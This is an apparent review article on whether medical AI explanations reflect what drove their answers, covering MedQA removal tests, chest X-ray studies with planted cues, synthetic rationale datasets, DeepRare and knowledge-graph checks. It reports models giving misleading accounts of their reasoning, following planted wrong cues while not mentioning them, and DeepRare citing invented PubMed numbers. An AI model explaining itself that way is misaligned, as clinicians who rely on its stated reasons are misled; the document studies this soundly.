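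They applied the method to 30 MedQA questions. They only removed details from these questions, rather than altering them, because it is hard to say how a small change in a test result should affect the answer.

| Model | Faithfulness | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.01 to 0.59 |

The table shows that all three models' explanations were loosely related to what affected their answers. GPT-3.5 is the weakest of the three models, but the intervals overlap far too much to conclude that better models give worse explanations.

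The individual cases are more informative. One question describes a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, has anorexia and refuses treatment. It asks for the best long-term treatment, and the options include cognitive behavioural therapy and in-patient psychiatric care. These are three of the details for Claude:

| Detail | Effect on the answer | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
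| She is alert and oriented | 0.32 | 0% |
| Her blood pressure and pulse | 0.07 | 100% |
| She refuses further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |

Claude's explanations never mention the detail that most affects its advice. That detail could be sensible to rely on, since an alert patient may be better suited to therapy outside hospital than a confused one. But a doctor who wanted to know what would change Claude's advice would wrongly look to the patient's blood pressure.

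The second language model, GPT-4o, sometimes made poor edits. In a question about a pelvic mass, it removed the ultrasound result that described the mass, but the question still asked which cells "this adnexal mass" came from. In a question about a heart attack, it listed the patient's reason for the visit and symptoms as separate details, though both were the same chest pain, sweating and nausea, so an edit could not remove one and keep the other. Matton and colleagues report these errors but consider the edits good in general.

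McMillan and colleagues point out that the correlation can be perfect even when the explanations present details with little effect as important. For example, if three details have effects of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and the explanations cite them 80%, 90% and 100% of the time, the correlation is 1.

### Answers that change anyway

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* uses a simpler test on more questions. Its researchers gave 150 MedQA questions to six models, asked each model for the key concepts behind its answer, and removed the concepts from the question one at a time. A concept counts as necessary if the answer changes:

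score = number of cited concepts whose removal changes the answer / number of cited concepts

Only 23.3% of the cited concepts passed. The average was higher for wrong answers (0.398) than for right ones (0.212), and the researchers call this a "correctness paradox". They suggest that models often reach right answers through shortcuts and then add a plausible explanation.

This assumes that the removals caused the changes, and the paper reports no control for answers that change on repetition alone. However, figures from its separate experiments allow a rough check. The researchers asked every question ten times, at a setting that makes the answers vary, and also asked three reworded versions with the same clinical content.

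| Model | Different answer on repetition | Different answer after rewording | Different answer after removing a cited concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 16% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 17% | 30% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 8% | 14% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 9% | 14% | 13% |
| MedGemma-27B | 4% | 10% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 27% | 51% | 28% |

For OpenBioLLM, removing a concept changed the answer about as often as asking the same question again. For GLM and MiniMax, removing a concept changed the answer about as often as harmlessly rewording the question. Removal clearly had an effect of its own only for the other three models. The comparison is imperfect because rewording alters the whole question and may lose a detail, and the removal test may have used a different setting. Still, if a concept is necessary only when removing it caused the answer to change, the true share of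 necessary concepts is probably lower than 23.3% for some of these models.

The same problem affects the correctness paradox. Models tend to be less certain when they are wrong, so more of their answers will change no matter what the researchers remove. The paper finds that models with less consistent answers to a question also have higher scores on it (a correlation of −0.47), which is what random changes would produce. Redundant clues could have a similar effect, since easy questions probably contain more of them. MiniMax scored 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones. To find out whether right answers have less faithful explanations, researchers would have to compare right and wrong answers to equally hard questions and subtract the changes that occur when a question is simply repeated.

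The paper's worked example has another flaw. A newborn has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, and the mother took lithium early in pregnancy. GPT-4o-mini chose "low PTH" (parathyroid hormone) and cited five concepts. Removing two of them, the facial features and the mother's substance use, left the answer unchanged. The researchers counted the other three as causal: the heart defect, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism. But the case never mentions the last two. The model inferred them, so the researchers couldn't have removed them from the patient's description. Either the answer changed by chance, or the researchers edited the answer option itself. Only one of the three concepts that the case does describe was causal, which would give a score of 0.33 instead of the reported 0.60.

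The paper also warns against trusting an answer because several models agree on it. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time on average, but their lists of concepts overlapped by only 8.8%. This low overlap may come largely from different names for the same idea rather than different reasons for the answer. Across repeated runs of the same question, a single model's lists overlapped by only 3% to 14%, even though its reasoning texts were mostly very similar in meaning.

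### What prompting and training changed

McMillan and colleagues tested whether changing the prompt could make explanations more faithful. They applied Matton and colleagues' measure to GPT-4.1-mini and two sizes of LLaMA 3, using 20 MedQA questions. They varied the number of solved examples in the prompt and whether the answer or the explanation came first. In one version, they hid the details of the case behind labels such as "[Location]". The model chose which details it needed and answered with only those visible, which was meant to stop the others from influencing it unnoticed. The table gives faithfulness, with accuracy in brackets.

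| Prompt | GPT-4.1-mini | LLaMA 70B | LLaMA 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.17 (92%) | 0.22 (78%) | 0.29 (44%) |
| Three examples | 0.21 (94%) | 0.15 (74%) | 0.14 (44%) |
| Ten examples | 0.21 (92%) | 0.15 (68%) | 0.28 (50%) |
| Answer first, then explanation | 0.06 (79%) | 0.15 (70%) | 0.42 (41%) |
| Explanation first, then answer in a separate step | 0.13 (84%) | 0.09 (71%) | 0.20 (50%) |
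| Only the details the model asked for | 0.18 (86%) | 0.12 (61%) | 0.25 (45%) |

McMillan and colleagues have too little data to support their conclusion that prompting strongly influences faithfulness. Most of the 90% intervals extend about 0.3 in each direction, and only two of the 18 exclude zero. No prompt was best for all three models. The highest score came from LLaMA 8B explaining an answer it had already given, which is the order that should most encourage rationalisation, and the same prompt gave GPT-4.1-mini its lowest score. Hiding the details did not consistently raise faithfulness, and it lowered LLaMA 70B's accuracy by 17 points compared with using no examples.

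Instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests, made a more consistent difference. It raised the score from 0.08 to 0.22 for the larger LLaMA model and from 0.02 to 0.29 for the smaller one. The intervals overlap here too, but both models changed in the same direction. McMillan and colleagues caution that faithfulness itself may not have improved. The untuned models wrote long, confusing explanations and changed their answers erratically after small edits, and both problems would add noise to the measure.

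### How doctors and laypeople rated the answers

In their final test, Afolabi and colleagues had GPT-5, Claude and Gemini each answer 30 questions from AskDocs, an online forum where people ask doctors for advice. Five doctors and ten laypeople rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them.

The doctors gave GPT-5 an average of 4.03 for medical accuracy, Claude 3.65 and Gemini 3.49, and rated GPT-5's answers the least likely to cause harm. The laypeople trusted GPT-5 and Claude almost equally, at 3.98 and 3.91. They found Gemini's answers the easiest to understand and GPT-5's the hardest. Among GPT-5's answers, those that doctors rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to follow.

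The panel was small, and the doctors agreed with one another only moderately. The researchers also limited the length of Claude's answers, which may have lowered its scores for completeness. A bigger problem is that the researchers describe the doctors' ratings as measures of faithfulness, which the doctors could not judge from the answers alone.

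## Written explanations of chest X-rays

A written explanation of an X-ray can be wrong about the image as well as about how the model reached its answer. In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) looked for both problems by adding cues to chest X-ray questions, much as other researchers had added hints to exam questions.

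They altered either the text or the image. *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal and Mahanta, 2026) lists the alterations as a fake radiologist's opinion, a leaked answer and a bounding box (a rectangle that marks a region). In the invented pneumonia case, the prompt might include a radiologist's opinion that the X-ray is normal. If the model then changes its answer to "no pneumonia", a faithful explanation has to mention that opinion.

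Moll and colleagues scored explanations from six vision-language models on clinical fidelity (the medical content), causal attribution (whether the explanation credits the planted cue) and confidence calibration (how sure the explanation sounds). The proprietary models scored 25.0% on attribution and the open ones 1.4%, although some open models gave equally accurate answers. The gap in fidelity was much smaller, at 36.1% against 31.7%, and the proprietary models were not always ahead. A hospital that chose a model by accuracy alone would not notice the difference in attribution.

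### How far radiologists agreed with the scores

Four radiologists also judged explanations, and Moll and colleagues compared their judgements with the evaluator's scores using Kendall's tau-b. This measure takes every pair of explanations and checks whether two raters put them in the same order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Tau-b also corrects for ties. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.670 means the raters ordered about 84% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance.

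| Axis | Tau-b | Pairs in the same order (ignoring ties) |
|---|---|---|
| Causal attribution | 0.670 | about 84% |
| Clinical fidelity | 0.387 | about 69% |
| Confidence | 0.091 | about 55% |

Given the last figure, the confidence score can't replace a radiologist's judgement or be used to rank models. The figure doesn't show that the evaluator is worse than a radiologist, because all three figures fall within the range of agreement among radiologists. The radiologists apparently disagree about confident wording too, so a better evaluator would not help until they agree on what it should measure. Agreement on fidelity is also too weak to rely much on a gap of 4.4 points. The attribution gap is the most reliable result, because it is large and comes from the score that radiologists agreed with most.

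### Naming a cue and following it anyway

Moll and colleagues also found that a model can acknowledge a planted cue without grounding its explanation in the image. *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) measured something similar on non-medical pictures. In one test, the model Qwen2.5-VL had to name the colour of a polygon. The researchers kept 50 pictures for which it had answered correctly without cues, then added marks that pointed to a wrong answer. In a second version, they also added a text hint for the same wrong answer.

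| | Marks only | Marks and text hint |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the endorsed wrong answer | 88% | 98% |
| Did so without mentioning any cue | 80% | 12% |

The explanations became much more open while the answers got slightly worse. On 40 of the X-rays, a prompt asking the model to acknowledge the cue reduced the unacknowledged errors from six to none, but the model still gave the endorsed wrong answer 39 times. If we counted only mentions of the cue, both changes would look like improvements. An admission is still useful to a doctor, who can discount the answer, but it doesn't mean that the model ignored the cue.

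Moll and colleagues found that text cues changed explanations more than visual cues did. The polygon test showed a similar pattern. When both cues were present, 35 of the 49 explanations for wrong answers mentioned only the text hint and three mentioned only the marks. Rahimiakbar and colleagues point out that the model may not have recognised the marks at all, in which case leaving them out would be more a failure of vision than of honesty. Text is also easier than a visual mark to mention in a written explanation. These results suggest that an explanation is less likely to disclose the influence of a letter code in the corner of an X-ray than that of a sentence in the referral note.

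### Whether the image affects the answer at all

An explanation that cites a visible finding can't be faithful if the model ignores the image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested whether models use the image by keeping a yes-or-no question fixed and swapping the X-ray for another patient's. One medical model, LLaVA-Med, answered yes to every question. Three other vision-language models did use the image, but when the new X-ray called for the opposite answer, they left about half of their originally correct answers unchanged. If a model reports fluid around the lung in both X-rays when only the first patient has it, it may have misread the second X-ray or relied on the wording of the question. If it relied on the wording, an explanation that describes the fluid would be a rationalisation.

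Ordinary accuracy tests can hide this. A language model that received no images scored 91.8% on the questions where the finding was always present, because it nearly always answered yes.

Bhowal and Mahanta tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They changed one clinical detail in the model's reasoning about a scan, such as whether a finding was present, and made the model continue from the edited text. LLaVA-Med switched to the answer implied by the edit in 73.5% of cases and MedGemma in 61.6%. Rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning altered only 3.3% and 0.5% of answers. When they presented the same edited text as outside evidence, LLaVA-Med followed it in only 33.3% of cases, so the result depends heavily on how the edit is presented.

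The researchers conclude that both models use their stated reasoning most of the time. However, LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged only 10.7 words, and an edited sentence that short may practically contain the answer. If the edited text says that the heart is normal in size, for example, a model only has to be consistent to answer that the heart is not enlarged. The models were much less consistent with edits about left and right, which they followed in 17.2% and 47.4% of cases. A model may also base its answer on reasoning that doesn't reflect the image. When the researchers replaced the scan with a grey square, both models became more likely to go along with edited text supplied as evidence.

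### When a clinician's reasons support a false statement

*Med-StepBench* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a convincing rationale can make a model accept a false statement about a scan. It used cancer scans that combine PET, which shows metabolic activity, with CT, which shows anatomy. The false statements came from changing a fact, such as the size of a lesion or the name of a disease. The models had to decide whether each statement matched the scan, sometimes with a rationale written by a language model or a clinician. The table gives the share of false statements that each model rejected.

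| Model | No rationale | Language model's rationale | Clinician's rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 96% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 98% | 74% |
| MedM-VL 3D | 90% | 86% | 72% |
| Med-Flamingo | 84% | 24% | 76% |
| MedM-VL 2D | 60% | 57% | 58% |

The clinicians' rationales lowered the rate for every model, though by only 2 points for MedM-VL 2D. The language model's rationales had no consistent effect. They helped both Gemini models slightly but severely harmed Med-Flamingo. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that clinicians' text is more persuasive because it resembles the reports in the models' training data. The clinicians may also have given more specific reasons. The experiment can't separate style from content, but having a language model reword the clinicians' rationales would help.

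The models seem to have made little use of the visual evidence even without a rationale, though Nguyen and colleagues describe the result as plausible text overriding that evidence. Without a rationale, at most 50% of the statements the models rejected were false. False statements make up at least half of every part of the benchmark, so rejecting statements at random would have been just as precise if this test kept the same proportions. With equal numbers of true and false statements, Gemini 2.5 Flash would have rejected about 96% of the true ones too. The clinicians' rationales may simply have made the models more likely to agree with any statement.

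### How developers write reasons for a known answer

Models learn to write medical explanations partly from examples, and developers often get these examples from other models. Dukre, Kolli and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Locate*, produced a collection of 182,573 rationales called MedChain. Each one accompanies a set of medical images and a question about where something is, such as a nodule that has appeared since the last scan. The answer is a box around the right region. They made the rationales like this:

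1. A medical vision-language model receives the images, the question and the correct box, and drafts an explanation.
2. A larger model receives the same material, usually with the draft, and writes the final rationale. Its prompt tells it to "behave as if you do not know the answer yet", to include one or two self-checks, and not to mention that it was given the box.
3. A filter removes rationales that are malformed, of low quality or end with a different box.

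The doubts in these rationales are artificial because the prompt required them, and models trained on the rationales learn to write similar ones. In one example that reads like a radiologist ruling out an alternative, a trained model describes a bright line inside the aorta and writes, "Is this simply calcification?" It then answers no, because the line is too regular, and concludes that the line is an implant.

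A medical expert checked whether 2,000 MedChain rationales were clinically plausible and fitted the images and the target, and accepted 98.25% of them. The other 35 had errors in their reasoning, although their boxes were correct. This review is evidence that the rationales are grounded, though it comes from one reviewer whose specialty the researchers did not record. It does not show that the rationales are faithful, and Dukre and colleagues state that they explain a known answer and do not record how any model found it. The researchers supplied the answer because a writer without it might produce a fluent argument for the wrong region.

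*OPENMEDREASON* (Baghbanzadeh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset with a stronger link to outside sources. Its core is 196,000 examples built from figures in biomedical articles. A medical model receives the image, the article's text about it, a question and the correct answer, and drafts the reasoning. GPT-5-mini then removes claims that the image and article don't support, and GPT-5 rejects examples that still contain unsupported claims or don't justify the answer. An internist reviewed a random sample of 100 cases and judged the reasoning in all of them to be "faithful" to the source material, meaning grounded in it.

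The rewriting prompt also forbids any mention of the article or of having received the answer. The finished text presents its findings as seen in the image, even if the writing model got them from the caption. A model trained on this text has to produce the same findings without the caption, and if it can't see them in the image, it can only guess them from the question.

### What a model can learn from these reasons

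Let x be the images, q the question, a the correct answer and r the rationale. The writing model produces r from x, q and a. The model in training has to produce r from x and q alone, then a. Training raises

log p(r | x, q) + log p(a | x, q, r)

The first term rewards the model for writing the expected reasons, and the second for giving the expected answer after them. Neither depends on what caused the answer. In the invented pneumonia case, a model that relies on the letter code gets the same reward for writing about the opacity as a model that relies on the opacity. This kind of training can teach a model which findings support a diagnosis and how to compare two scans, but it doesn't reward the model for reporting a shortcut. It may even encourage models to settle on an answer early, since the text they imitate is written to support a particular answer from the start.

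The rationales can still improve answers. Dukre and colleagues trained one small model on boxes alone and another on boxes and rationales. They also tested the second model without letting it write any reasoning, and with a rationale from a different task inserted. The table gives the average intersection over union between the predicted box and the correct one.

| Task | Trained on boxes | Trained on rationales | Same model, no reasoning | Same model, wrong rationale |
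|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a change between aligned scans | 66.8% | 82.9% | 82.2% | 65.2% |
| Find a change between unaligned scans | 66.6% | 81.3% | 80.9% | 80.2% |
| Follow a structure through several images | 58.3% | 64.8% | 55.3% | 46.7% |
| Find the same structure in another view | 56.2% | 54.0% | 49.7% | 39.6% |
| All eight tasks | 71.4% | 75.0% | 72.0% | 62.8% |

Dukre and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is not decorative, but this is true only of some tasks. When the model had to follow a structure through several images, its advantage disappeared without the written reasoning. The reasoning seems decorative for changes between unaligned scans, where removing or replacing it made little difference. The model kept almost all of its 15-point advantage there without it.

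That advantage may also be overstated. The two training runs differed in other ways, and an earlier model trained only on boxes scored over 83% on both kinds of change, though it used a different base model and more data. The large drops with a wrong rationale show that incorrect text can mislead the model but, as Dukre and colleagues acknowledge, not that the model's own rationale reflects what it relied on.

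OpenMedReason reports a more worrying result. Baghbanzadeh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on their examples, then tested it on new questions from the same source, once with real images and once with blank ones. They scored the reasoning partly on perception, meaning how many expected image findings it stated correctly.

| | Accuracy | Perception score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, real images | 47.1% | 34.3% |
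| After training, real images | 78.5% | 65.2% |
| After training, blank images | 58.9% | about 39% |

Given blank images, the trained model described the expected findings slightly better than the original model did with the real images. (The last perception score is calculated from the reported drop of 40.6%.) Baghbanzadeh and colleagues emphasise that, of the five models they tested with blank images, theirs kept the highest scores. This is hardly a strength for medical explanations, since a model given a blank image should report that the image is blank. The model's scores were much higher with the real images, so it did use them, but it had also learned which findings usually go with which questions. On two benchmarks less like its training data, its average accuracy rose only from 29.0% to 32.5%.

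Developers could instead collect reasons from people who have not yet reached an answer. In *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) recorded 501 radiologists and trainees from 71 countries as they read chest X-rays, talking through their reasoning and using a cursor to trace the areas they were looking at. Sharma and colleagues report that the 103,592 accounts they collected were more accurate than reasoning written by leading vision-language models. The accounts include real hesitation, which MedChain could only prompt a model to imitate. But a model trained on them still learns to reproduce a radiologist's reasons, which may differ from what its own answer depends on.

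## Rare disease diagnosis with linked evidence

A disease is rare if it affects fewer than 1 in 2,000 people. There are more than 7,000 rare diseases, most of them genetic, and patients often wait over five years for a diagnosis. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepRare, a system that suggests diagnoses and links its reasons to sources that a doctor can open.

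### One patient's route through DeepRare

One patient had far-sightedness, astigmatism, poor vision and an abnormal fundus (the back of the eye). The correct diagnosis was optic atrophy 1, a genetic disease that damages the optic nerve.

DeepRare describes patients in the terms of the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of more than 18,000 abnormalities. Each term has a code, such as HP:0002205 for recurrent respiratory infections, so software can compare patients whose doctors used different words. The system handles a patient like this:

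1. A language model picks out the signs in the doctor's notes, and a matching program converts each one to the closest term in the vocabulary. It drops any sign without a close match.
2. Agents, which are programs with their own search tools, look through the web, medical journals, rare disease databases and a bank of 67,795 earlier cases. Two older diagnostic programs and a language model also suggest diseases.
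3. The host, a language model that coordinates the work, proposes five diseases.
4. If the patient has had genetic testing, a program called Exomiser ranks the gene variants by how harmful they look and how well they fit the signs. The host then revises its list.
5. The agents search for each proposed disease, and the host judges whether it really fits the patient. If the host rejects all of them, the system goes back to step 2 and retrieves more material.
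6. The host ranks five diseases and writes a few sentences on each, with numbered references. Another program removes links that don't open.

Exomiser ranked a blood disorder first for this patient and did not place optic atrophy in its top five. DeepRare ranked optic atrophy first. Its explanation was that the patient had a variant that cuts short the protein made by the gene OPA1, and that damage to this gene is known to cause similar eye problems. It moved the blood disorder down to fourth place, with the comment that the disorder had no clear connection to the eyes.

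DeepRare can make mistakes in its first step, converting patient records. Doctors who checked the conversion of 367 records judged 13.1% of DeepRare's results incorrect, compared with 58.4% when a language model did the conversion alone. In one case, the conversion dropped "recurrent" from "recurrent hypoglycemia" (low blood sugar), a detail that might matter for the diagnosis.

### How often the first guess is right

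The table gives the share of patients for whom the first disease on the list was correct.

| Information given | Patients | DeepRare | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs only, seven public datasets | 5,426 | 57.18% | 33.39% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning) |
| Signs only, Xinhua Hospital | 163 | 64.4% | 54.6% (five specialists, on average) |
| Signs and genes, Xinhua Hospital | 168 | 69.1% | 55.9% (Exomiser) |
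| Signs and genes, Hunan Children's Hospital | 162 | 63.6% | 58.0% (Exomiser) |

The figures in the top row are averages over datasets, so a set of 40 patients counts as much as one of 2,283. When every patient counts equally, DeepRare's score falls to about 44% and Claude's to about 28%. DeepRare's lead is still large, but the language models in the comparison date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones might do better without DeepRare's added components.

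The specialists each had at least ten years of experience with rare diseases and could use search engines, but not AI. They worked from the same list of standard terms as DeepRare and never met the patients. In the Xinhua dataset, each patient's list had only four terms on average. The result therefore shows that DeepRare is better than specialists at diagnosing from a short list of signs, which is not how specialists normally diagnose patients.

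The comparison with Exomiser is more informative because Exomiser is part of DeepRare. DeepRare's other parts added 13 points to Exomiser's accuracy at one hospital and about 6 at the other.

### What each part contributed

Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the system and measured the accuracy of its first guesses again. In the table, "other tools" means the web and literature search and the older diagnostic programs. The last row includes only patients whose diseases were not in the case bank.

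| Dataset | Full system | No case search | No other tools or self-check | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMEDIS (624 patients) | 73.2% | 36.9% | 70.0% | 35.5% |
| LIRICAL (370) | 51.6% | 39.5% | 41.4% | 31.1% |
| HMS (88) | 54.5% | 50.0% | 47.7% | 47.7% |
| MME (40) | 72.5% | 42.5% | 62.5% | 2.5% |
| Diseases not in the case bank (153) | 37.3% | 30.7% | 30.7% | 26.1% |

On RAMEDIS, removing the case search halved the accuracy, while removing everything else lowered it by only 3 points. Zhao and colleagues deleted exact duplicates from the case bank, but they report that it still held very similar cases for RAMEDIS and MME. The case bank will have no such case for a patient with a newly described disease, so the last row is probably a better guide to how DeepRare would do on that patient.

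If removing the literature search barely changed how often the first guess was right on RAMEDIS, the journal articles cited in the explanations for those patients can't have made much difference to accuracy. They may still have affected individual rankings, improving some and worsening others with little effect on the average.

### What the doctors approved

The abstract of the Nature version of *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (2026) reports that expert review found 95.4% agreement on DeepRare's "reasoning chains". The full text describes a narrower test. Ten rare-disease doctors reviewed 180 cases, with three doctors per case. They rated each reference rather than the steps of the reasoning, and counted a reference as accurate if it was "both reliable and directly relevant to the model's final diagnostic decision". On average, they rated 95.4% of references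 as accurate.

This is good evidence that the references are mostly real and on topic, which is a modest form of groundedness. It doesn't show that the diagnosis is right, because a reliable article about the wrong disease is still relevant to the model's decision. Zhao and colleagues mention that some references failed because the diagnosis was wrong, but the first guess is wrong so often that many references for wrong diagnoses must have passed. An article can also be relevant to a disease without supporting the sentence that cites it.

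In one of the paper's own examples of failure, a newborn died with high levels of ammonia in the blood, caused by a deficiency of the enzyme CPS1. DeepRare ranked a closely related disorder, OTC deficiency, first. Its explanation cited a similar case in support, but the baby in that case had a third disease, propionic acidemia. Another reference was a guess by a language model inside the system. The explanation also cited sources numbered up to 15, although the reference list ended at 11.

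For a patient with hypophosphatasia, a bone disease, the references included a declaration on population policy and two papers on head and neck cancer. Their PubMed identification numbers were 12345678, 23456789 and 34567890, so the model probably made them up. DeepRare's link check only tests whether a page opens, so it can't catch an invented number that belongs to a real article.

These examples are not typical, since Zhao and colleagues chose them to illustrate failure. They also had three specialists classify 200 cases in which the correct disease was missing from DeepRare's top five:

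| Main problem | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Gave the wrong weight to the findings | 41.0% |
| Chose a disease that looks almost the same | 38.5% |
| Chose a related disease | 15.5% |
| Stated a false medical fact | 2.5% |
| Misused the retrieved evidence | 2.5% |

Most wrong diagnoses therefore came with explanations whose facts were sound. A doctor who opened every link would have found few of these mistakes.

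### Testing whether the references drove the ranking

None of this establishes that the explanations are faithful. The host reads the retrieved sources before it makes the final ranking, so they may well influence it. But the final prompt instructs the host to give each disease's name and rank before the reasons, and encourages it to cite as many sources as it can. These instructions can yield a well-referenced justification whatever determined the ranking. The prompt also forbids listing the self-check from step 5 as a source, presumably so that the references name original documents. The reference list therefore omits a step that can remove a disease from the ranking.

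Deleting sources would test this more directly. Researchers could save everything DeepRare retrieved for a patient, switch off further searching so that it couldn't find a deleted page again, and rerun the system from the first list of proposals. For a source r cited in favour of disease d, they would calculate

effect(r) = P(d ranked first | all sources) − P(d ranked first | all sources except r)

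Suppose optic atrophy ranks first in 18 of 20 runs with all the sources, but in only 9 of 20 without a cited database entry. The effect of that entry is 0.45. The researchers would then delete a page of similar length that DeepRare had retrieved but not cited. If optic atrophy still ranks first in 17 of 20 runs, the effect of that page is 0.05, and the citation correctly identified a source that affected the diagnosis. If both effects are near zero, the host may have produced the diagnosis without relying on the entry and added the reference afterwards.

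The same fact often appears in several sources, so the researchers should also delete all the sources about a disease at once. They could edit sources too. For example, if they changed the diagnosis in a cited case report from optic atrophy to another eye disease, a host that relied on the report should become more likely to rank the other disease first.

### Checking each step against a knowledge graph

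DeepRare's host can write anything about its sources. Some researchers constrain the reasoning more strictly by comparing it with a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are medical entities, such as diseases, symptoms and drugs, and whose links are known relations between them. One link might record that a disease causes fever, and another that a drug is unsafe for people with asthma.

VeriLLMed, which Xiang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLLMed*, built for developers of medical language models, uses a graph to look for errors after the model has answered. They tested it with GPT-5-mini on 530 diagnostic questions from MedQA. The model had to give its reasoning as a chain of diseases and symptoms, along with its answer. The software matched each item to a graph containing 19,236 diseases and 1,361 symptoms. It also searched the graph for the shortest paths from the findings in the question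 to the correct diagnosis, and a language model removed paths that were irrelevant to the case. The software then looked for three kinds of error:

| Error | Condition |
|---|---|
| Relation error | The model steps from A to B, but the graph has no path from A to B |
| Branch error | The graph has a path from A to the correct diagnosis, but none from B |
| Missing error | The model leaves out a finding that leads to the correct diagnosis and not to the model's answer |

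Two developers who had helped design the tool used it to look for patterns. One found that the model often left out fever as a clue to immune diseases and chose infections instead. He added to the prompt a few solved examples in which the patient had vague symptoms such as fever but no infection, and accuracy rose from 81.5% to 84.3%. The other developer added examples about itching, and accuracy rose to 85.5%.

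Xiang and colleagues point out that these were not controlled studies. The rise to 84.3% represents about 15 more correct answers, but only eight of the questions the model had got wrong fitted the fever pattern. The rest of the gain must have come from other questions, perhaps because any solved examples would have helped or because answers vary between runs. Adding the same number of unrelated examples would show how much of the improvement came from the graph.

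The definition of a relation error is also loose, because a path can be any length and the links between symptoms and diseases work in both directions. Fever connects to influenza, influenza to cough, and cough to lung cancer, so a step from fever to lung cancer would pass. In a well-connected graph almost everything can reach almost everything else, so a flagged step may often reflect a gap in the graph instead of a medical error. This may be true of the many flagged steps that went from itching to skin disorders, an ordinary inference for a doctor even if it was wrong for those patients.

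Doctors could not use the whole method on a new patient either. Only the relation check would work, because finding a branch error or a missing error requires the correct diagnosis, which nobody has yet.

### Training medication advice on graph facts

*RES-MR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph at an earlier stage, to train a model that recommends drugs for hospital patients. For each patient, the software retrieves the facts directly linked to the patient's diagnoses and procedures, plus the entries that best match the clinical notes. These are mostly single links, such as one between a drug and the condition it treats, rather than long chains of reasoning.

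GPT-5 receives these facts along with the patient's record and the drugs that doctors prescribed, and writes an explanation that connects them. A smaller model with 8 billion parameters learns to produce the explanation and then the prescription. In one example, it recommends the diuretic furosemide together with potassium, and explains that the supplement replaces the potassium that the diuretic removes.

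Further training then rewards the model for good prescriptions:

reward = (1 − ρ) × benefit − ρ × risk

The benefit is higher when the drugs match the real prescription or resemble drugs that the graph lists as treatments. The risk is higher when the drugs interact with one another or resemble drugs that the graph lists as unsafe for the patient's conditions. The weight ρ changes during training so that safety counts more as the model becomes more accurate. Each patient also has a risk limit based on the drugs they have taken. This is a questionable guide, since a patient may have received risky drugs by mistake or because there was no alternative.

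The table gives results on hospital records from Boston. Overlap is the number of drugs that appear in both the recommended and the real prescription, divided by the number that appear in either.

| Model | Overlap | Drug pairs that interact |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method for overlap (FLAME) | 0.260 | 12.9% |
| Best earlier method for interactions (MoleRec) | 0.245 | 10.4% |
| RES-MR without graph facts | 0.224 | 16.3% |
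| RES-MR without written reasoning | 0.241 | 14.7% |
| RES-MR | 0.280 | 10.3% |

An overlap of 0.280 is slightly better than it sounds. If the doctor and the model each chose 15 drugs, they would agree on six or seven. The doctor's prescription isn't always the best one, so some disagreements may be harmless.

Removing the graph facts made the prescriptions worse on both measures, so the model does use them in general. This result establishes more than the reference ratings did for DeepRare, but it doesn't show that the facts in a particular explanation led to that patient's prescription. GPT-5 had already been given the prescription when it wrote the training explanations, as had the writing models for MedChain, and the reward formula has no term for the explanation.

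Wang and colleagues asked three people with medical or pharmaceutical training to compare RES-MR's explanations with those from other systems for 50 patients. The reviewers preferred RES-MR's explanations, and so did GPT-5. GPT-5's preference is weak evidence, because RES-MR learned to write explanations from GPT-5's examples. The human ratings are better evidence, but they measure whether an explanation is reasonable and easy to verify, not whether it is faithful.

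### What a graph cannot rule out

A graph is most useful for catching invented facts. If a model claims that a drug treats a condition and the graph lists that condition as a reason to avoid the drug, the software can reject the claim without a doctor's help. But false facts accounted for only 2.5% of the DeepRare failures that specialists classified, and a graph would probably have missed most of the others. The patient with hypophosphatasia had a low level of the enzyme alkaline phosphatase, which pointed to the right diagnosis, and a positive antibody test, which is common in many conditions. DeepRare gave too much weight to the antibodies and suggested an autoimmune disease. Both findings are linked to the diseases they suggest, so a graph that records only whether a link exists can't show which finding deserves more weight.

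Graphs are also least complete for the diseases that rare disease doctors need the most help with. Researchers identify about 260 to 280 new rare genetic diseases a year, and a correct step to one of them will fail the check until someone adds the disease to the graph. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that missing or outdated relations can produce false errors. Loosening the check lets more correct steps through, but also more bad ones, as the path from fever to lung cancer illustrates. For rare diseases, it seems safer to have a doctor look more closely at a step whose link is missing than to have the software delete the step.

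More graph facts don't always help a model either. *MedCoG* (Zhao, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found that adding retrieved graph paths lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 89.55% to 87.43% on the full MedQA test and from 41% to 37% on 100 especially hard questions. Irrelevant paths seem to have caused these drops. But when GPT-4o also received worked examples of similar questions, adding the graph paths raised its accuracy on the hard questions from 42% to 50%. RES-MR's gains may therefore depend on training the model to use the facts it retrieves.

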